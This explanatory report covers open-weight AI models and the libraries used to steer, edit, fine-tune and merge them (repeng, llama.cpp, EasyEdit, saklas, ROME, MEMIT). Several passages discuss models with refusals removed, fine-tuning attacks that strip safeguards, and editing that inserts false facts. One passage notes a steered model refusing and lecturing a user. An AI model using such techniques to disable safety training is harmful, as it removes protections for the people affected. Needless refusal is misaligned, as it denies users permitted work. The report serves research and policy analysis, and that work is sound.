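# Open tools for steering and editing AI models, and whether release policies and compute thresholds constrain their use

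## Open-weight models and the ways to change them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download. People can then run and change the model, whatever its licence says. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are well-known families of such models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers their developers control, and customers use them over the internet. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the capabilities of open-weight models trail those of the leading closed models by less than a year. Free software now lets people who had no part in building an open-weight model change its behaviour, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

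These models are usually not fully "open source", though many people call them that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. That omission hardly matters for changing how a model behaves, because the weights are enough.

### One question on its way through a model

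A large language model has billions of weights. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a National Public Radio story, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through the model's layers, a series of processing steps that each have their own weights. Each layer mixes in information from earlier in the text, does arithmetic with its weights and passes the updated lists to the next layer. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. They last only while the model is working on this text, and a different question produces different activations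 from the same weights. After the last layer, the model scores every token it could write next, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude between this question and its answer. Researchers found activity that represented Texas, a word the question never uses, and then a link from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the California one, the model answered "Sacramento", though the question and the weights were unchanged. Anthropic admits that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, but the swap is good evidence that the Texas step helps produce the answer. Anthropic could make the swap because it holds Claude's weights. A paying customer of Claude cannot, whereas anyone who has downloaded Llama can at least try the same thing on Llama.

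### Traits as directions

A "Texas pattern" is usually understood as a direction. A list of *d* numbers marks a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and moving in a direction in that space raises some of the numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an input about the Matterhorn would land far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness" at once.

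The best-known illustration comes from older language models. There the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman", which gives

emb("queen") ≈ emb("king") + *v*

where emb stands for a word's list of numbers and *v* is one fixed vector for the change from male to female. If flattery or honesty works the same way, a person who has found the right *v* can add it to the activations to get more of the trait, or subtract it to get less.

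*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for this idea. Researchers have reported directions for sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal (a model's trained habit of declining requests it treats as harmful). The evidence is more mixed than the idea's popularity suggests. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the puzzles in one analogy test but under 30% in a larger one. Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem as points on a spiral, so neither is a single direction.

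A trait can also look absent because the researcher has defined it badly. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a simple linear test of the activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead used the test to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is meaningful only for a stated model, location within it, definition of the trait and set of test data. A direction that a steering tool uses in one model may therefore be useless in the model's successor, and someone would have to find it again.

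### Five ways to change what a model does

*AI Steerability 360*, a free toolkit from IBM (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts methods of control by whether they act on the input, the weights or architecture, the activations, or the choice of each output word. It uses "steering" for all four, though in its narrower sense the word covers only changes to the activations.

Prompting acts on the input. The user writes instructions or examples, and the model's internals stay as they were.

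Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on selected examples, adjusting its weights slightly at each step. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, even when the dataset is harmless and commonly used.

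Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, while the model runs. Miehling and colleagues call these changes "ephemeral" because turning off the steering software restores the original model.

Model editing calculates new values for particular weights and writes them into the model without ordinary training. Editing and steering are closely related. *Steer2Edit* (2026), for example, presents a way to turn a steering direction into lasting edits to individual model components.

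Merging combines the weights of two or more finished models into one set, in the simplest case by averaging them. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, stresses that it needs no further training data and little or no optimisation. People merge models to combine their strengths. For example, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the people behind them, reports that some people merge models that no longer refuse requests with others that reason better.

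| Way | Access it needs | Does the change last? | Can the original developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text box | Only while the text stays in the conversation | Yes on the developer's own service; no on a private copy |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a training service that the provider sells | Yes, in the new weights | Only if the customer uses the developer's service |
| Steering | The activations, so in practice a copy of the model | Only while the steering software runs | No, on a private copy |
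| Model editing | The weights | Yes, in the new weights | Only if someone publishes the result |
| Merging | The weights of at least two compatible models | Yes, in the new weights | Only if someone publishes the result |

Lasting changes to a model are also easier to distribute. Fine-tuning, editing and merging each produce a file that works like any other model, and the next owner can use it without knowing how it was made. *Steer2Edit* warns that edited models may circulate without a clear record of where they came from. Sharing a steered model, however, requires passing on the steering vector and the software that applies it, along with the weights.

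### What closed access prevents

Customers of a closed model can usually only send it inputs and receive its outputs. The developer can monitor this traffic, block abusers, and fix or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. It could have stopped offering the file, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

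Some closed models can also be fine-tuned, because their providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a fine-tuning attack that worked on both Llama 2, which is open-weight, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closed. The paper argues that if fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from either kind of model, restricting the release of weights does not fix the deeper weakness.

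The argument is right about fine-tuning, but it mostly does not apply to steering, editing and merging, which need access to a model's internals that a training service does not normally give. A provider that runs the training can also inspect the examples, test the result and close the account. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, grant that closed models can be misused, including through fine-tuning, but say their providers have more direct ways to monitor and respond. Those methods can fail, but the developer of an open-weight model does not have them at all for a private copy.

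### Refusals in the weights and filters around them

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Developers then have large numbers of workers show it when and how to refuse, as WYSU describes, and use further training to build this behavior into its weights. The model still answers some harmful requests, a few of them only because the user phrased them as a poem, and refuses some harmless ones.

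A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the request before the main model receives it or the answer before the user does. A company that hosts a chatbot may filter a dangerous request, rely on the model to refuse it, filter the answer, and log the exchange. A downloaded copy has only the model's own refusal, unless the person running it adds filters. Developers also publish filters alongside their weights. Casper and colleagues think them valuable, but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The filters are mainly useful to people who want them, such as a company building a homework helper.

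This is why disputes over open-weight models so often return to refusal training. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only protection that still applies once the weights are released. Like everything else in the model, it consists of weights and activations, so the methods in the table can be applied to it. Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude, which concerns missing knowledge rather than harm. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people, but recognising a familiar name switches that default off. When the researchers switched it off manually, Claude consistently answered that Michael Batkin, a person it had no information about, plays chess.

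### From developer to user

Between the training of an open-weight model and the moment somebody uses an altered copy, the work may pass through seven sets of hands:

1. The original developer trains the model and publishes its weights.
2. A tool author writes software for steering, editing, fine-tuning or merging, and need not ever publish a model.
3. A modifier uses such software to change someone else's model.
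4. A repackager compresses or converts the result so that it runs on ordinary hardware, and publishes that copy.
5. A hosting site stores all these versions and makes them easy to find.
6. An application builder puts one of them inside a product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool.
7. The user types the request.

Srikumar and colleagues, who drew up a similar map for the non-profit Partnership on AI, caution that steps in the chain can repeat, run in parallel or drop out, and that one company may fill several roles. In 2024 they used a single group for the people who adapt models, those who optimise them for different hardware and the services that support both. Later evidence supports splitting that group. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied five years of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, and found that a new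 layer of intermediaries had formed between the developers of base models and their users. Among models with refusals removed, 10a Labs found that modifiers and repackagers were mostly different people, with only 24% of the modifiers also repackaging.

Developers can also derive many models from a single open-weight model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the descendants of one IBM language model on Hugging Face and counts 146, many by developers outside IBM. A rule that binds IBM does not automatically bind those developers, and a rule that removes one descendant does not remove the others.

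Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of ability: ordinary users, who never touch the weights; skilled developers; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. They put more weight on what passes between these levels than on any single level, because once an expert team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it without the skill to modify the model themselves.

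A lawmaker could in principle place a duty on any of the seven. The developer might have to withhold the weights or train them to resist tampering, the modifier might have to answer for the altered model, the hosting site might have to take it down, and the user might face penalties for what they do with it. Some of these duties would apply before the weights are public and others after thousands of copies exist, which raises the question of when a rule can still change what people do.

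## Libraries that steer a model while it runs

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so the user can turn its effect up, down or off between questions. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues survey this research, which they call "representation engineering", in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). They suggest that it may give more flexible control than prompting or fine-tuning, with less data. The software has become much easier to use since 2023, but evidence that steering works reliably has accumulated more slowly.

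### Making a steering vector

Suppose someone wants a model to write more formally. Most libraries follow some version of this recipe:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in formality and in as little else as possible, such as the same letter to a landlord in two registers.
2. Run every text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the records for the formal texts, average those for the informal ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, *v*.
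4. While the model writes its answer, add a multiple of *v* to the activations at that layer. The later layers then carry on from the changed numbers.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, write the last step as

h' = h + αv

where h is the list of activations before the change, h' is the list after it, and α is the strength. A positive α adds more of the trait and a negative one takes some away.

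Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the formal texts average (2, 1) at the chosen layer and the informal texts average (0, 1). Then

v = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)

The second number is the same on both sides, so it cancels. If the model is partway through an answer with activations h = (1, 3), and the user has set α to 0.5, the library computes

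h' = (1, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 3)

The first number has moved to the formal average, and the second, which may relate to the topic of the answer, is unchanged. With α = −0.5, the result would be (0, 3), at the informal average.

Subtraction cancels only what the two sets of texts have in common. If all the formal letters were also longer, *v* would contain some length as well as formality, so the choice of words matters a lot. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Theia Vogel, a programmer who writes as vgel, wanted a vector for the difference between a drugged and a sober model. Vogel used the phrase "sober from psychedelic drugs" for the sober half of each pair, because "sober" alone would also have covered sobriety from alcohol.

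Libraries differ in how they compute the steering vector. *Activation Addition*, an early method from 2023, needed only one pair of prompts, while later methods use hundreds. vgel takes the difference for each pair and uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the single direction that best accounts for those differences, rather than averaging them. It also repeats the calculation at many layers, so its "vector" is really a list of vectors, one for each layer.

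The strength α has no standard unit. Doubling *v* and halving α gives the same result, and the length of *v* depends on the method and the model. Miehling and colleagues used a strength of −10 to make a Llama 2 model less sycophantic, whereas vgel calls 2 a middling value for a Mistral model. Anyone who moves to a new model or library has to find a workable strength by trial and error.

### Conditions and learned vectors

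The basic recipe pushes on every token of every answer, which is often more than the user wants. A bank might like formal replies to complaints and a more relaxed tone elsewhere. Conditional steering adds a check before the push. IBM Research's *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path* describes one such method, CAST, which uses a second vector to recognise when the push should apply. In simplified form, with a condition vector c and a threshold t,

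h' = h + αv if h · c > t, and otherwise h' = h

where h · c means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the second number in the example above happened to track complaints, the bank could set c = (0, 1) and t = 2. The activations (1, 3) would score 3 and get the push towards formality. The activations (1, 1) would score 1, and the library would leave them alone. IBM's own examples add refusals: a company can have its model decline prompts that contain hate speech, or that stray from a permitted topic.

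Steering can also depend on where the model is in the text. Xu, Mei and colleagues applied three vectors only at the breaks between steps of a model's reasoning, strengthening the one for carrying out a calculation and weakening those for second-guessing and changing course. A small model then used 40% fewer tokens on a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. A larger model from the same family used 13% fewer tokens with this method, but its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

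Learned vectors come from training instead of subtraction. The software starts with an arbitrary vector, measures how likely the model is to produce the desired answers with it, and adjusts the vector to make those answers more likely, without changing the model's weights. Some versions learn a small calculation instead of a fixed vector. One of these, LoReFT, has 2rd + r adjustable numbers, where d is the length of the activation list and r is a small number the user picks. For d = 4,096 and r = 4, that is 32,772 numbers at each point of intervention, in a model with billions of weights. Learning takes more data and skill than subtraction, but it has done better in tests.

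### From laboratory instruments to chat programs

Steering software grew out of research into how models work. Researchers needed to stop a computation partway through, read the activations, overwrite some of them and see what changed. TransformerLens, which Miehling and colleagues date to 2022, and nnsight are libraries for doing this. Their users are programmers who know how a model is built and which activations they want to read or change.

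In October 2023, a group that included researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the paper *Representation Engineering* and its code. Vogel turned the idea into a Python package, repeng, in January 2024. By Vogel's account, generating the paired texts takes about ten lines of code, and computing the vector takes about a minute. In *Representation Engineering* (2024), a comment on Vogel's post, the outside programmer Willison found the vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". The package could not make vectors for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, according to Ecosyste.ms' *repeng* (2024), a directory's copy of the project page.

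llama.cpp, a free program that runs compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers, then made steering available to people without a powerful graphics card. It could load vectors exported from repeng, and in June 2024 it gained its own tool for making them. GitLink's *cvector-generator* (2024), a mirror of the code, includes instructions for running the tool on an ordinary processor. Steering was still awkward to use. In a request that Good First Issue reproduces, one user describes building a web page with sliders to steer a model during creative writing, and having to restart the server after every change. A later release, recorded in NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*, extended steering to the supported models that still lacked it, including Qwen3.5.

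University groups then tried to save users from writing their own code. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *EasyEdit2*, a toolkit from Zhejiang University for people without "extensive technical knowledge". It includes ready-made vectors, ways to combine several at once, and an online demonstration. They say a single example is enough to steer with. A month later Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) released *Dialz*, a package from Cardiff University with tutorials, existing sets of paired texts, and a display that colours each word by how strongly it matches a vector. Users can use the display to check whether a vector captures the intended trait before they steer with it.

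Xu, Mei and colleagues report that EasySteer, also from Zhejiang University, runs 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two earlier libraries. They tested a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on one graphics card, with many requests at once, long answers and steering at all 28 layers. EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens a second, against 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng. With one request at a time, it was only about 1.6 to 2 times as fast, so most of the gain seems to come from vLLM, the underlying engine, which handles many requests together. An earlier version of the paper put the speedup at 5.5 to 11.4 times.

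A hobbyist running a single chat would notice a modest improvement. The result matters more to a company with thousands of customers, because in the batch test, steering reduced the engine's speed by only 6.5% on long answers. A provider could therefore offer a steered model at close to the price of an ordinary one.

IBM's AI Steerability 360 is for developers who want to compare methods. They can chain several kinds of control and score the combinations on the same task. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower than libraries that use vLLM, and that finding the best settings for a method remains difficult.

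The most accessible of these tools, saklas, came from outside the universities and large companies. It appeared in April 2026, and Ecosyste.ms' *saklas* (2026) preserves its documentation. The user types the name of any concept, "from 'angry' to 'bacterium'", and the model being steered writes five pairs of contrasting texts in each of nine subject areas. The software then computes the vector from these texts and applies it in a chat window, where arrow keys change the strength. It runs comfortably on a MacBook and can serve as the backend for existing chat programs. A later version, which PyPI's *Activation steering and trait monitoring for HuggingFace transformers* describes, added a browser interface. The project has since changed its name to drowse.ai, according to PyPI's *saklas is now drowse.ai*.

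| Tool | First release | Licence | What the user needs | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeng | January 2024 | MIT | Some Python | A vector in about a minute |
| llama.cpp's vector tool | June 2024 | MIT | The command line | Steering on ordinary computers, for compressed models |
| EasyEdit2 | April 2025 | MIT | Editing settings files; no code for the online demonstration | Ready-made vectors and ways to merge them |
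| Dialz | May 2025 | Open source | A few lines of Python | Paired texts, scoring and word-by-word displays |
| EasySteer | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Python and a graphics card; a web interface for trying it out | Speed with many simultaneous requests |
| AI Steerability 360 | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Python | Combining and comparing methods |
| saklas | April 2026 | AGPL-3.0 | Installing a package and typing commands | Steering on any concept the user can name |

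The licences do little to limit use. MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and redistribute the software for any purpose. AGPL-3.0 requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share its source code, but it also allows use for any purpose. Xu, Mei and colleagues say in their ethics statement that steering "should be restricted to legitimate research and safety-enhancing applications", but the licence they chose does not require this.

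### Steering on someone else's computer

Hosted services let people steer a model without downloading anything. Most rely on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into many thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction and a short description, usually written by another AI model. A user can search for a term such as "formal language", pick a feature and turn it up, without needing paired texts.

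Neuronpedia is a public website for exploring such features. Miehling and colleagues listed its interactive steering page among current tools in March 2026. EasySteer can fetch features from the site, so a user can look for a concept there and apply its vector on their own computer.

The main commercial attempt came from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a paid interface that offered steering for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and described it as the first hosted service of its kind. Goodfire had deprecated its demonstration page and programming interface by February 2026, according to an update on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The company is moving the work into a broader platform called Silico, according to API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire*.

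Goodfire's Ember service had controls that a downloaded library lacks. According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and safety researchers had to apply for access to them. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs. But according to its list of announcements, Goodfire had also published its autoencoders for two Llama models in January 2025. Anyone who saved them can still steer private copies of those models without the service's filters.

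### Does steering beat asking?

The simplest alternative to a steering vector is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Please write formally." *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning. It tested whether they could make two small Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, work each of 500 concepts into their answers to unrelated instructions. The steering methods could use 144 example texts for each concept. For prompting, another AI model wrote a tailored instruction.

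A judge, also an AI model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Two perfect marks and a 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but any zero makes the overall score zero, even if the answer is full of the concept and reads well but ignores the question. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its scores on the other half, so the steering methods had a fair chance.

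| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2-billion model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

The difference of averages, the method in the formality example, scored about a quarter as high as a good prompt at steering. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while the best learned vector did not. A direction that is poor at producing a trait can still be good at detecting it. The difference of averages was among the best detection methods, and when given one text with a concept and one without, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time.

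The verdict is weaker than it appears for two reasons. First, LoReFT came second, and whether it counts as fine-tuning or steering depends partly on definitions. Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, while Xu, Mei and colleagues class it as steering because it changes activations, not weights. Second, the choice of concepts probably favoured prompting. Wu and colleagues took them from automatically written descriptions of autoencoder features, and they concede that these often concern particular words more than broad qualities. It is easy to tell a model to mention a bridge, but a setting like "slightly more formal than usual" is harder to put into an instruction, so steering with an adjustable strength has more to offer there.

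Steering has done better in later tests with broader traits. Xu, Wang and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 more positive. The share of positive answers rose from 59% to 73% with a difference-of-averages vector and to 67% with an automatically written prompt, and the vector reduced fluency less. Siddique and colleagues gave a Mistral model 150 prompts likely to bring out stereotypes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 (least stereotyped) to 10. On race, the average was 7.1 without intervention, 5.0 with an added sentence asking for fairness, and 2.2 with steering. On gender, steering was only slightly better than the added sentence, at 4.3 against 4.5.

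The race result is weaker than it looks. The rating covered only stereotyping, so a model that refused to answer would score very well. In the example the researchers print, the steered model refuses to write a stereotyped story and lectures the user instead. The competing prompt was also a single stock sentence, whereas Wu and colleagues had a model write a new prompt for each concept. Much of the disagreement between these studies may be due to how much effort each team put into the prompt.

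The measured effect of steering also depends on the type of test. Xu, Mei and colleagues used a vector to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 51% to 63%. When the model had to answer the questions in its own words, as chatbot users mostly want, the same vector raised its accuracy only from 43% to 45%.

Research in 2026 has focused on making steering less erratic. *FineSteer* (2026) steers only when a condition is met, so ordinary questions go through unchanged, and it composes a vector for each question it steers. It reports a 7.6% improvement on a truthfulness test with little loss elsewhere. *CAUSAL-STEER* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) aims for smooth control over style, including formality, and lists instability among the faults of existing methods.

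### Too much of a good thing

Steering at high strength damages fluency first. At a strength of 1, vgel's psychedelic vector made a Mistral model pitch a television show full of "vibrant colors". At 2.2, the pitch began normally, then turned into broken characters and a long row of the letter o. On the scale in saklas's documentation, 0.1 to 0.3 is a soft nudge, answers stay coherent up to about 0.6, and the output is "gibberish" from 0.8 upwards.

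Too much strength can also make the output worse while leaving it grammatical. When vgel steered the model away from honesty and asked what it would tell a boss after a late night out, a strength of −2 produced the excuse that the sky had been green. A strength of −1.5 produced a more plausible one, that the party had been a work event. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the strength made every method worse at following instructions, and that at the earlier layers they tested, even the concept itself eventually faded. Xu, Wang and colleagues warn users of EasyEdit2 that a larger strength setting does not reliably help.

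Other side effects arise because the directions for different traits overlap. The saklas documentation lists a similarity of 0.78 between the directions for "creative" and "hallucinating" in one small Gemma model, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If both directions have length 1, a push of 1 along the first also moves the activations 0.78 along the second, so anyone who makes that model more creative should expect it to make more things up. In a demonstration by Xu, Mei and colleagues, a model steered towards happiness had to comfort someone whose dog had died, and described the loss as "a very special and joyful occasion".

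Steering a model toward one trait can also change its safeguards. According to vgel, *Representation Engineering* (2023) found that a happiness vector could make a model so giddy that it lost its caution about a dangerous weapon, though nobody had aimed the vector at refusals. Steering had the opposite effect on the Mistral model, which refused to write a stereotyped story it would otherwise have written. These are single examples, so they cannot show how often this happens. In 2026 Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited the safety of difference-of-averages vectors, arguing that researchers had documented how brittle steering is but had hardly studied its effect on safety.

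A company that steers a model only for tone would be wise to repeat its safety tests with the vector switched on, at the strength it plans to use, because the original developer tested the model without it. Miehling and colleagues note that side effects may also appear in behaviour nobody thought to measure, which is a harder problem. Deliberate attempts to suppress refusals use different methods and have much stronger results.

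### How many people steer?

Public figures suggest that these libraries have a small but persistent following. On GitHub, where programmers share code, users can give a project a star. The repeng project had 493 stars in December 2024, and SourcePulse's *repeng* later listed 675. SourcePulse's *EasySteer* lists 258 for that library about ten months after its creation. The saklas project had three after twelve days. A star works much like a bookmark, so it shows interest but not necessarily use. Star counts also leave out people who steer through another program.

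Release dates are just as ambiguous. piwheels' *repeng* (2024) lists seven versions of the package released between January and December 2024. A gap after that could mean that interest faded or that a small program was finished. Download counts, the other common measure, include automatic installations by test servers and exclude people who copy the code directly.

Citations have a different limitation because they reflect what academics use, while hobbyists who write fiction or build characters seem to do a good deal of steering and publish nothing about it. The saklas documentation calls repeng the tool "most people might reach for", yet Miehling and colleagues leave it out of a list of about ten steering tools, along with llama.cpp. Siddique and colleagues do discuss repeng, and Xu, Mei and colleagues test their own library against it.

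Steering has become a standard part of software people install for other reasons, which is a better sign that it will last. The maintainers of llama.cpp added it to every model that lacked it, and Debian Linux includes llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* in its development branch. Millions of people could in principle steer a model with a program they already have. How many do is unknown and will be hard to find out, because steering a private copy produces no new model for a hosting site to count.

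## Libraries that rewrite facts stored in the weights

Unlike steering, model editing makes a lasting change, and most research on it concerns facts. Training a model is expensive, and some of what it learns soon goes out of date, for example when a country elects a new leader. Researchers developed editing methods to correct a single outdated fact in minutes, without retraining, but the same methods can also insert a false one.

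### A layer as a lookup table

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early open-weight model, recalls a fact. They recorded its activations on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They then reran the prompts with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They repeated this noisy run, restoring one original activation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect.

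Each layer contains a block of weights that Meng and colleagues treat as a lookup table, W. A key, k, is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying W by k gives a value, Wk, which holds properties the model associates with that subject. To change a fact, the software first finds a new value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer. It then needs a table W' that returns v* for k. In simplified form,

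W' = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The bracketed term is the gap between the desired value and the value the table currently returns. Multiplying this gap by kᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a table of the same shape as W. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of the key, scales the correction so that the edited table returns the desired value for that key.

The table W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns every key unchanged. For k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1), the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and kᵀk = 1, so the correction has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives W' with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited table sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1).

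The second key was safe because it is at right angles to the first. A key that overlaps with k is less lucky. The old table returned (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, and the new one turns it into (0, 1.4). To limit this kind of damage, the real method replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ:

W' = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys that occur when the model reads a sample of Wikipedia. Suppose the sample contained (0.6, 0.8) a hundred times, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. The output for (0.6, 0.8) would move only to about (0.59, 0.81), but the output for (0, 1), which the simple formula left unchanged, would become about (0.74, 0.26). This happens because the full formula minimises the total squared error over the sample, so a small error on a common key can outweigh a large error on a rare one.

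Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model then generated text saying he invented the first vaccine. Its text about the physicist Robert Millikan still wrongly called him an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

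### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one correction for many facts together:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to the table, K holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the gaps between the wanted and current values. ROME forces the new fact to come out exactly right, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. It also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. With 10,000 false facts inserted into GPT-J, the new answer beat the old one in 98.9% of cases. For similar subjects, the true answer stayed ahead in 73.7%, down from 83.5%. ROME, making the same edits one after another, scored about 50% on both measures, no better than tossing a coin.

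Each method came with its own code and data format until Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) of Zhejiang University released *EasyEdit*, a free library that gives many of them a common interface. The library has tutorials for beginners and an online demonstration. EasyEdit2, the steering toolkit, is from the same university. Ten edits to a Llama model with 7 billion weights took 188 seconds with ROME and 169 with MEMIT. MEND took 6 seconds after training a separate network to predict the changes. These methods used between 31 and 46 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than an ordinary gaming computer has. The browser tool *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which uses EasyEdit, lets people try out edits and look for failures.

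### Does the edit work, and does anything follow from it?

The early success rates were too high because the tests were too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 2 to correct questions it had answered wrong, then asked it those questions in the normal way. Six methods averaged a 38.5% success rate, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The older tests fed the model the correct answer token by token as it wrote, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after that point.

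Even a successful edit often leaves related facts unchanged. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives an example in which an edit changes who the model names as Alice's father. The model still names the same mother, although by the paper's rule her mother should now be the new father's wife. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in the ROME paper that edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's landmarks.

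*SUIT* (2025) measured such consequences after 100 single edits about well-known subjects. Logical consequences followed in 19% of cases with MEMIT, 21% with AlphaEdit (a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge) and 26% with SUIT (the paper's own method). All three methods scored zero on one of two tests that required combining the new fact with another.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) propose in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that this happens because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it. They found a set of weights that many different edits rely on, and could reverse the edits by switching off those weights. Blocking the same weights during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. If the old fact is still in the weights, asking about it in a different way can presumably still bring it out.

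### Damage to everything else

A single edit can ruin a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* reproduces one such case, in which ROME edits a subject that is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator in the formula was about a thousand times outside its normal range, and so was the size of the weight change. Less severe damage is more common. In the SUIT tests, facts that the edit should not have affected came out right in 60% of cases with AlphaEdit, 50% with SUIT and 22% with MEMIT.

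Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that some damage is hard to avoid. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by c in a direction where their typical size is s, the relative change is

R = |c| / s

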